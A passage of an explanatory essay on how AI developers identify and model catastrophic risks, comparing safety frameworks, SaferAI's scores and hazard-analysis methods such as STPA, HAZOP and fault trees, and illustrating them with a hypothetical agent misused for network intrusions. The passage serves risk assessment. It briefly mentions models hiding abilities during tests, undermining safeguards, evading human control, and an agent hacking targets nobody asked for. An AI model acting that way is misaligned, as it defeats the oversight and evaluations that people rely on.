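The criteria can also remove a class. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. A gradual shift in public opinion would probably fail the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks, so a developer that followed both documents would still have to assess it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

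In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The objection is strongest against the requirement that risks be measurable, because being hard to measure does not make a risk smaller. OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody can measure cannot trigger a safeguard. That is a good reason not to set thresholds for unmeasured risks, but OpenAI could still list them separately. An earlier beta version of the framework did something similar by setting up a workstream to identify "unknown unknowns".

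Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy introduced a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports that Anthropic describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect in July and keeps both. In principle, a report on all deployed models can capture risks that build up across several releases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the greater transparency but cautions that the documents still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

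Google DeepMind and Meta each took a different approach in the versions of their frameworks that the nonprofit SaferAI assessed for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Google DeepMind covered cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and separately considered whether a model could use its reasoning to get around human control. It linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define severe harm.

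Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, wrote scenarios for each and listed the abilities that might enable them. One outcome was a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network followed the best security practices. This is specific enough to test, but it excludes most of the companies that novices would attack, because those are poorly defended. Another outcome was widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Its victims are closer to the ones novices would choose, but fraud is a different crime from breaking into a network. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so the obligation might have lapsed if another model had the same ability.

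### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, a developer could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

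| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% |

The score for identifying risks covers three tasks: classifying known risks, finding unknown ones and modeling how each could lead to harm. OpenAI did best at classifying known risks, with 63%, partly because it divided the risks of autonomous AI into four categories, including hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. Google DeepMind came next with 43%.

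Every developer scored 10% or less for finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company, indicated that *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. No developer described a process intended to discover new classes of harm.

Meta scored highest on risk modeling, at 41%, for its scenarios and its commitment to map causal pathways. xAI scored 31%, largely for setting out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The other ten developers scored between 4% and 29%, and none of the 12 published a probability or severity for its risk models.

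The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment but did not judge the commitment's quality. A developer could earn credit for describing an unimportant scenario in detail, or lose credit by keeping good work private. This limitation matters less for definitions, since outsiders can hold a company only to a definition it has published. But xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model, despite having promised to share evaluation results.

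The ranking also warrants some caution. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%, and scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The finding that almost all the companies failed to search for unknown risks is more reliable than the one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Harms that cross the boundaries

Suppose a novice tells an agent to steal a company's customer list, and the agent decides on its own to hack the company's accountant too. Stealing the list is misuse, while hacking the accountant looks like misalignment because nobody asked for it. But the agent would not have hacked the accountant without the novice's crime. A team that studies misuse may test only whether the model obeys criminals, and a team that studies misalignment may test only how it behaves for honest users. Neither would then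 test whether the model goes beyond what a criminal asks for.

Domain classes work better in this case, since both break-ins are cyber attacks. The Code also treats sources of risk as a list to draw on, so an assessor can record both the novice's motives and the agent's disregard for the law under the same risk. In a scheme that allows only one source, the assessor should put the harm in both classes but count it only once when adding up probabilities.

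A size floor separates harms that have the same cause. Suppose novices use a model to disable the networks of two hospitals in the same way. One hospital switches to paper records and three patients are seriously injured, while at the other, 51 patients die. Only the deaths exceed California's floor, although the model did the same thing both times. The difference comes from the hospitals' preparations, which the developer cannot see or control. A developer that fixes the fault only after an event above the floor will have ignored a useful warning from the smaller event.

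The choice of floor is also partly arbitrary. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, xAI's is more than 100 deaths, and OpenAI's is in the thousands. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. Two assessors could agree about everything a model might do and still disagree about whether it poses a "catastrophic" risk, so it is better to state the number than to rely on that word.

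With a closed list of harms, a developer knows what to test and when it has finished, and an outsider can check whether it assessed each item. But a new kind of harm stays off the list until somebody adds it. An open list can cover the new harm immediately, but it is difficult to show that a developer should have thought of a harm it missed.

The Code names specific risks and also requires developers to search for others, which seems better than doing either alone. A developer that adopts this approach should also record which risks it considered and rejected, why it rejected them, and when it will reconsider them. Cohere, for example, excluded radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems replicating themselves, arguing that the methods for studying their likelihood were immature. Immature methods are a reason to record the probability as unknown rather than low, and to set a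 date to reassess it.

A regulator could use such a record to check whether the search took place and whether the reasons made sense, but would find it much harder to tell whether a different search method would have found more.

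## Methods for identifying hazards, step by step

An analyst looking for hazards can start from what experts already fear, from the parts of a system, from a particular accident, or from the people and programs meant to prevent accidents. The starting point strongly affects what the analyst finds and in how much detail.

To compare the methods, suppose a developer is about to sell access to an AI agent that it has trained to refuse requests to break into networks. A monitoring program flags suspicious accounts, and a small team decides whether to suspend them. The developer wants to know how novices might still use the agent for damaging intrusions, and what else it should worry about.

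### Expert workshops and red-teaming

In an expert workshop, the developer asks invited specialists how people could use the agent to do harm, then groups their answers and lists the most serious. The procedure doesn't set how general or specific each entry should be. A former detective might write "more extortion of small firms", while a hospital's security manager might describe a particular night when patient records disappeared. If nobody from a small company attends, the list may leave out small companies' problems, and readers would have no way to tell.

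*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Consistent with this, SaferAI gave developers low scores for finding unknown risks.

Red-teamers start from a working model. They choose a harmful goal, try to get the model to achieve it, change their approach when it refuses, and write down what worked. In open-ended red-teaming they also choose the goals themselves, so they may find hazards the developer had not thought of. Each finding is a specific event, such as a tester with no security training getting the agent to break into a practice network on a certain day, using certain requests. Somebody then has to work out what class of harm the event belongs to.

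As with other searches, red-teaming that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not draw out everything the model can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also points out that red-teamers do not cover possible threats systematically, and that more capable models may recognize a test and adapt to it.

Informality also lets people raise hazards that no form covers, and both methods are quick to set up. They are weakest when a developer has to show that its search was complete, because neither a list of worries nor a folder of transcripts records where nobody looked.

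### Failures and deviations

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst lists a system's parts and writes down what each part is for, how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. Many versions also score each failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection, so that engineers can deal with the worst first. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces early methods of this kind to military technology of the 1940s.

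The output is a worksheet with a row for each failure. For the agent, part of it might look like this:

| Part | What it is for | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | Flagging suspicious accounts | It misses one | A novice goes on breaking into companies |
| Account records | Showing who used the agent | They are incomplete | The team does not know whom to suspend |
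| Model | ? | ? | ? |

The rows for the monitoring program and the records are useful and easy to fill in. The row for the model is much harder, because a model has no single intended function. If the analyst writes that its function is to carry out users' instructions, then a model that breaks into a company on a novice's orders has done its job, and the worst outcome never appears in the worksheet. The analyst could add that the model must not help with intrusions, but that requires already knowing about the hazard the exercise was meant to find.

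Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same point about engineering in general. FMEA covers scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe. An analyst who looks only for failures will miss scenarios that are unsafe even though everything works reliably.

Dividing the model into smaller parts does not help much to identify hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the model with a power grid, where engineers can list the generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. A neural network does not divide into parts with separate jobs, despite years of research into its inner workings.

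In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method long used in the chemical industry, a team starts from what each section of a plant should do and applies guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *other than*. If a pipe should carry ten liters of acid a minute, the team considers what would happen if there were no flow, too much, too little, flow in the wrong direction, or something other than acid in the pipe. The team works through one section and one deviation at a time, recording causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation that could really occur.

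Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for frontier AI because it assumes well-defined sections with a clear design intent and does not allow for adversaries. HAZOP's guide words, such as "more" and "reverse", are hard to interpret for a system that might be writing a poem or repairing a database. The method also looks for deviations from intent, but an agent that follows a novice's order exactly does not deviate from what the novice intended.

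HAZOP works much better on a safeguard, because a safeguard does have an intended function. The agent should refuse to break into a network without the owner's permission. Applied to that intention, the guide words quickly produce a list:

- *No*: the agent does not refuse.
- *Less*: it refuses but gives most of the help anyway.
- *More*: it also refuses to help a company test its own network.
- *Late*: it refuses after doing most of the job.
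- *Other than*: it announces a refusal, but a program that it started keeps running.

A developer could turn each of these into a test. But they are all ways an existing safeguard could fail, and the developer built that safeguard because it already knew about intrusions. HAZOP would help much less with noticing that the developer has no safeguard against some other harm.

### Working backward and forward

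Fault trees and event trees are most useful once somebody has chosen an outcome or a trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains how both work. To build a fault tree, the analyst puts an unwanted "top event" at the top and works down to the combinations of lower-level events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

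For the agent, the top event might be that a novice uses it to complete a damaging intrusion. A simple tree could require all of these:

- The novice wants to rob a company.
- The agent does not refuse.
- The team does not suspend the account in time.
- The agent finds a way into the network, OR the novice buys access that somebody else has obtained.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, which both contain the motive, the missing refusal and the late suspension, and differ only in how the novice gets in. A reliable refusal or a prompt suspension would therefore block both routes, whereas making the agent worse at finding a way in would block only one. An analyst can see this without knowing any probabilities.

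An event tree runs forward from a trigger, such as a novice asking the agent to break into a company. The agent may refuse. If it doesn't, the team may suspend the account in time. If that fails, the company's defenses may stop the intrusion, and if they don't, the company may be able to restore its systems before it loses much. Four yes-or-no steps could produce 16 combinations, but success at any step settles the outcome, so this tree has only five endings: a refusal, a suspension, a failed intrusion, a small loss and a large loss. The path to each ending is a scenario, with its steps in order.

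In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees. Carlucci and colleagues object that both methods trace accidents to failures of individual parts, and that event trees need a clear trigger, which a gradual harm may not have.

The objection about triggers is sound, because a slow change in public opinion has no obvious starting event, although a novice's intrusion does. The objection about parts applies more to how engineers have usually drawn the trees than to what the trees can contain. An analyst can easily include a novice's motive, as the tree above does. A more serious problem is that a neat tree looks complete even when it isn't. The tree above leaves out a novice who opens a new account after every suspension, and nothing in the diagram shows that this case is missing.

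### System-theoretic process analysis

INCOSE's slides describe a spacecraft that crashed because its software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 meters above the surface. Thomas (2024), in an introduction for engineers, traces the false signal to the landing legs, which vibrated as they unfolded. Shutting down the engines would have been correct on the ground. An engineer could have inspected the legs, the computer and the engines separately without finding a broken part.

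*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) deals with accidents like this one, in which the parts work but the control of them is inadequate. Nancy Leveson, who proposed the accident model behind it, wrote the standard guide with John Thomas. The method of Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as companies losing money or data. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the designers can control, and turns each hazard around to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.
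2. **Draw the control structure.** The analyst draws boxes for the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, and for whatever they control. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. Here, the team controls accounts by suspending them, and the monitoring program's flags are its feedback.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
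4. **Find the loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct action might have no effect.

The team's power to suspend an account illustrates the third step.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The team leaves open an account that a novice is using to break into companies |
| Somebody takes it when they should not | The team suspends a company's security staff while they are using the agent to stop an intrusion |
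| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team suspends the account after the novice has copied the customer records |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restores the account before finding out who was using it |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why a suspension might come too late. This could happen without anything breaking. Flagged accounts might wait in a queue over a weekend, or the monitoring program might report only when a session ends. The team might also see the warning in time but believe that the user is a professional tester with the company's permission.

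The scenarios also show that flags must be reviewed quickly enough to stop an intrusion. A team that reviews its flags once a day, however good its judgment, could not reliably stop an intrusion as fast as some of those in the FBI's warning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies the timing and duration of control actions as particularly hard problems, because AI systems can act much faster than the people who control them.

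People new to STPA tend to struggle with the fourth step, where they have to invent explanations. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) responds with a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### Naming a hazard before the causal chain

STPA and Guide 51 use the word "hazard" differently. Under Guide 51, the agent's ability to exploit weaknesses in networks is itself a hazard. Mylius quotes the STPA handbook, which defines a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. VTT, a Finnish research organization, describes an STPA hazard as a precursor state that designers do not want to occur.

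For the agent, an STPA hazard might be that *a person who could not break into a network unaided can direct an agent that is able to do it, and nobody can stop the agent in time*. The analyst does not need to specify who the person is, how the agent would get in or which company would suffer, because the definition of a hazard allows worst-case surroundings. Some people want to rob companies, and some companies have poor defenses. At this stage, the analyst asks only whether the system could get into a state where those two facts would be enough to cause a loss.

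The fourth step adds causal detail, mostly about what led to the hazardous state. A loss scenario explains how the system got into that state, perhaps because of a queue or a mistaken belief, but it need not describe each thing the novice did afterward. An analyst can therefore write the constraint that the team must be able to stop an agent before it completes an intrusion, and start work on it without knowing the route to any particular victim.

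The boundary limits how vague the hazard can be. "Criminals exist" is not a hazard for this developer, because the developer cannot control it. "The model could do harm" is not one either, because it does not describe a state that anyone could design out. The resulting hazard is usually moderately abstract, which is close to the most useful level for a claim about a class of harm.

Another drawback of assuming the worst is that the list includes hazards that would cause a loss only through an extraordinary coincidence alongside hazards that would cause one every week. Analysts also still have to think of the losses and hazards themselves. Mylius assumed that a threat model had already supplied the hazards, and illustrated the method with one of the 18 on the list. STPA is therefore better for working out how a known kind of loss could occur than for discovering new kinds of loss.

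### STPA on AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a developer's internal use of an AI agent for research, taking the theft of valuable information as the loss to prevent. The causes he found included a software bug, pressure to finish work quickly, and security staff who lacked the authority to enforce a decision. Testing the model alone would not reveal the last of these. He compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case and found factors that the sketch did not address, though it was not meant to be exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

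Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three quite different systems. Researchers in the Netherlands were designing one to warn doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. Researchers in Canada were developing another to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. The third was an image generator of the kind artists use for storyboards. Rismani and her co-authors drew on this experience to write PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. Four people tried out an early draft.

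They drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, covering different parts of its development and use. The losses went well beyond physical injury. Those for the sepsis warning included a baby's death, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy, and those for the image generator included a loss of creativity and diversity.

The most common unsafe control actions were malfunctions, such as a pump that cannot release enough insulin, and FMEA might well have found those too. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, and the rest from failures of communication, such as a team receiving the wrong safety requirements or having too little time to meet them before a launch. Problems between teams are easy to overlook when working from a list of parts, because they do not belong to any part.

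These cases show that people can apply STPA to AI systems with few changes. They are weaker evidence that it suits general-purpose models, since two of the three systems had a single medical purpose and none was an agent. They also do not show that STPA finds more hazards than other methods, because no separate team applied another method to the same systems.

### Whose diagram, and how long a list?

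The hazards that STPA identifies depend heavily on who draws the control structure. An analyst who draws the boundary around the developer will list control actions such as refusing requests and suspending accounts. Including the companies that novices might attack adds actions such as patching software and restoring backups, each of which can go wrong in many ways. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards.

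Even who controls whom can be a matter of judgment. In the sepsis case, a doctor who can ignore the warning controls its use, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the system in effect controls the doctor. Rismani and colleagues add that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for decisions people make together, and that the analysts' values affect the result.

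Carlucci and colleagues reply that qualitative methods always involve judgment, and that STPA makes those judgments open to inspection. This is a fair reply, because a reviewer who sees that the diagram omits the companies' defenders can object, but might miss the same omission when reading the minutes of a workshop. But a judgment that is open to inspection can still be wrong, and how closely separate teams agree needs to be tested by experiment.

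The output can also be very long. A diagram with five controllers that can each take six control actions gives 30 actions and 120 combinations to consider before anyone writes a loss scenario. Some analysts now use language models for much of this work, which reduces their effort but can make the lists even longer.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyze a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then helped them merge the hazards into 50.

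Some of the 50 were worth finding. Hong and his co-authors had not expected that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas, or out in dangerous conditions. Another entry, that the system had no central dashboard, is more a missing feature than a hazard. Hong and his co-authors explored safeguards for only three of the 50, and they report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. If analyzing a trail finder can produce more than a thousand hazards, it is hard to imagine a complete list for a system that can also write software and give medical advice.

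Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, address a different weakness: a language model may skip something. Their program creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. With models from five vendors, the method produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

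Filling every slot does not guarantee a complete analysis, because the language model also writes the list of controllers, and no similar check catches what it leaves out. If it omits the team that suspends accounts, the program will fill every slot without covering late suspensions. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that tools of this kind may cite safety standards that do not exist, or produce requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

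Quality also depends on the underlying model. Tetteh and colleagues ran STPA on their own program to see whether it would arrive at the eight rules they had written for governing such tools. A strong pair of models recovered all eight, and a weaker pair recovered three. Recovering rules the researchers had already written is easier to measure than finding unknown hazards, so the result is better evidence of the gap between the models than of how complete any analysis is.

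The four steps don't rank the hazards. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left theirs unranked because they had no operating data and thought that estimates of likelihood would give a false impression of precision. Mylius suggests that a developer could pick the worst loss and work only on the unsafe control actions connected to it, since the analyst records which hazards and losses each action could lead to. This sorts the list by severity, but the developer still needs some idea of likelihood before deciding what to fix first.

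Developers may also object to the expense. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for that amount of work, although Thomas, who helped write the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the report on the trial.

### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

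Wisakanto and colleagues start from an index, which assessors use to sample the possible harms from several directions. It has four main categories, which for the agent might include the following:

- *Capabilities*: what the system can do, such as planning a long task.
- *Domain knowledge*: what it knows about a subject, such as the weaknesses of common software.
- *Affordances*: the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access and the freedom to run unattended.
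- *Impact domains*: where the harm occurs, among individuals, in society or in the natural world.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of related hazards, and finally single hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, while the lower ones contain examples that assessors add to. Assessors can choose their level of detail, covering only the groups in a quick assessment or going through each aspect in a thorough one.

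For each aspect, assessors carry out a *bottleneck analysis*, in which they hold everything else fixed and consider what harm would become possible if that one aspect reached its highest plausible level. For example, an agent might know no more about software than before but be able to use more tools and work longer without a person. It may then do the job for novices who previously received advice they could not follow. More tools and autonomy probably explain part of the jump from RAND's chatbot trial to the agent that solved its challenges, though better models probably helped too.

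Assessors also look separately for hazards of *competence* and *incompetence*, a distinction that Chin's scheme makes too. An agent that breaks into a company on a novice's orders is a hazard of competence. If the novice tells it to copy a customer list and it wipes the company's only backup by mistake, that is a hazard of incompetence. The distinction fills the gap in the FMEA worksheet by making assessors consider harm from a model that is working well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms.

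Finally, assessors look at how aspects interact. The agent's ability to plan, its knowledge of security and its access to a company's systems might each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest examining pairs methodically and relying on known or imagined threats for larger groups.

After finding a hazard, assessors turn it into a scenario, working forward from the system with event trees or backward from the harm with fault trees. They then assign the scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. This means they need a causal chain to rate a hazard, though not to list it. The assessment produces a log of the scenarios and their assumptions, and a report card showing the highest risk level found in each group.

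The framework favors breadth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a general-purpose model because overlooking an entire class of harm is probably worse than misjudging the details of one. An assessor who has to work through the heading for social and psychological knowledge is less likely to consider only hacking.

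But assessors still have to work out which hazards belong under each heading. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may fixate on the examples provided and miss more unusual risks, and that a deep assessment takes considerable time and expertise. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. In 2025 the workbook was still an alpha version undergoing its first user tests.

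### Combining the methods

Different methods suit different stages of the search. A developer could use a workshop to propose losses and the aspect-oriented index to look for subjects that the workshop missed. It could then use STPA to find how its own controls might fail to prevent those losses, and HAZOP to examine one safeguard at a time. Trees take more effort per hazard, so it makes sense to save them for the few hazards that matter most. Red-teamers can test the resulting list, and should also have some time to ignore it and try whatever they like.

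The findings should go into one record that notes which method produced each one. If every serious hazard came from the workshop, the workshop may have worked very well, or the people who filled in the other forms may have copied from it.

| Method | Starting point | Needs a causal chain? | Strongest use | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | What the participants know and fear | No | Proposing new losses quickly | Whatever nobody in the room thinks of |
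| Open-ended red-teaming | A working model | Yes, one that the testers carry out | Proving that a danger is real | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out |
| FMEA | A list of parts | Yes, from a failure to its effect | Equipment and software with a definite job | Harm when every part works |
| HAZOP | The intended function of each section | Yes, from a deviation to its causes and consequences | Checking a particular safeguard | Harm that involves no deviation |
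| Fault tree | An unwanted outcome | Yes, backward | Finding safeguards that block several routes | Causes that nobody drew |
| Event tree | A trigger | Yes, forward | Following what happens as defenses hold or fail | Gradual harm with no trigger |
| STPA | Losses | Not to name a hazard; causes come in the last step | Finding weaknesses in how people and programs control a system | Controllers left out of the diagram, and which hazards matter most |
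| Aspect-oriented analysis | An index of the system and what it can affect | Not to list a hazard, but to rate it | Covering many kinds of harm | Hazards unlike the examples in the index |

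## How much causal detail to put in a risk model

After finding a hazard, a developer still has to estimate how much harm it might cause. For misuse, the simplest estimate multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that each one succeeds and by the average loss. This table applies this estimate to intrusions by novices, using invented figures.

| | Without the model | With the model |
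|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 6% |
| Average loss | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $21.6 million |

In this example, the model adds $19.6 million a year to the expected loss. Even this rough calculation gives some guidance on safeguards. If the developer suspended enough accounts to bring attempts back to 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $7.2 million, whereas bringing the average loss back to $100,000 would only reduce it to $18 million. Cutting the chance of success to 2% would also reduce it to $7.2 million, but the table does not show how to do that. To find out, an analyst has to break the 6% down into the steps of an intrusion, and it is hard to know how detailed that breakdown should be.

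### From a scenario to a dollar figure

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go fairly far. Their method, developed at SaferAI, has six steps.

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyber attacks, Murray and his co-authors suggest categories that give about 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense contractors, and favor those with historical precedents. From the rest, they pick scenarios that reflect the different ways AI could help attackers, by making attacks better, more frequent or possible for the first time.

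Next, the analyst divides each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the steps of the attack and the damage. Murray and colleagues keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate it. They leave it whole if choosing particular sub-steps would introduce more error than letting the expert consider every possibility at once, which is often true when data already exist on how often the whole step succeeds. They also avoid steps whose outcome would change which steps the attacker takes next. This keeps the model simple, but it may underestimate the chance of success, because a real attacker who fails at one thing may try another.

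The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot planted errors.

The analyst then needs evidence of what AI can do. Red-teaming and uplift studies are more thorough, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly, so Murray and his co-authors use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They choose benchmarks that no model has yet mastered and rank the tasks by difficulty.

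In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the scenario. They imagine that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve, and estimate what each number in the scenario would be if the attackers had that model. They do this for about five levels of difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using language models to simulate the experts.

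Finally, a computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions, then repeatedly draws a value for every quantity and calculates the annual damage. The results support claims such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion." This describes uncertainty about the average, and the average can look modest even when a single year could be disastrous. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such extreme losses separately.

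The method also leaves out any route that nobody wrote down. Modelers can account for such routes with a *leak* term, the probability that the outcome happens in a way the model does not include. Murray and his co-authors acknowledge that they have not covered every route but set this term to zero for simplicity. Leaving it out is a serious omission when estimating a whole class of harm.

### What the cyber study found

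In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. They divided each attack into at most 14 broad stages and assumed that the attack fails if any stage fails. They had considered a detailed attack tree for a typical company network but decided against it because no single network is typical, data on particular setups are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers.

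The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Even one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts also worked on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

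For the ransomware scenario without AI, the study estimated 10 groups, 200 attacks per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Total damage is therefore about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers extrapolated from the groups' ransom income to similar criminals worldwide. They got about $600 million, compared with $813 million in recorded ransom payments for 2024. The comparison assumes that these criminals all earn roughly the same, but it is a sensible way to test a detailed model against a recorded total.

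With the AI systems of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for this scenario ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year (the 5th to 95th percentiles), a difference of about 200 times. The human experts expected larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

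In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated risk. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, which is possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall comes from the method and is not evidence about AI.

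Amateurs committing invoice fraud gained the most, which fits the claim about novices. But that result came entirely from simulated experts, and across the nine scenarios AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The study also assumes that attackers can get around every safeguard, and does not model how defenders might respond with AI. Both choices probably raise the estimates.

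The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. This is a good reason, because someone who thinks an estimate of 200 attacks a year is too high can say so and recalculate the total, whereas a phrase like "significant uplift" is hard to correct.

### A network without attack chains

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* starts from a developer's or regulator's need to decide whether a risk has become intolerable. It proposes using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a set of possible states, whose probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it.

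SaferAI's researchers also combine their numbers in a Bayesian network, so the two proposals differ mainly in what the variables stand for. Many of the variables in the SaferAI models are stages of an attack, while those in the threshold proposal are conditions of the whole system, such as how convincing AI-written messages are, how easily attackers can get the tools, and how well email filters work.

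Defenses are therefore part of the network from the start. The paper's discussion of phishing, the sending of deceptive messages by attackers, shows why this is useful. In one experiment it cites, 54% of people clicked a link in targeted emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. An analyst who used only the first result would exaggerate the danger.

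A very small network for novice intrusions could have two causes and one outcome. The probabilities here are invented too.

| Can the model carry out most of an intrusion unaided? | Do small companies' defenses keep pace? | Chance that novices cause over $50 million in losses this year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% |

The analyst can calculate probabilities from the network without describing an intrusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability and, independently, a 40% chance that defenses keep pace. The overall chance of losses above $50 million is then 34%. If a test shows that the model has the ability, that chance rises to 60%. If the analyst later learns that defenses are keeping pace, it falls to 30%. The analyst can also reason backward from losses to ability. If the analyst knew only that losses had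 exceeded $50 million, the probability that the model had the ability would rise from 50% to about 88%.

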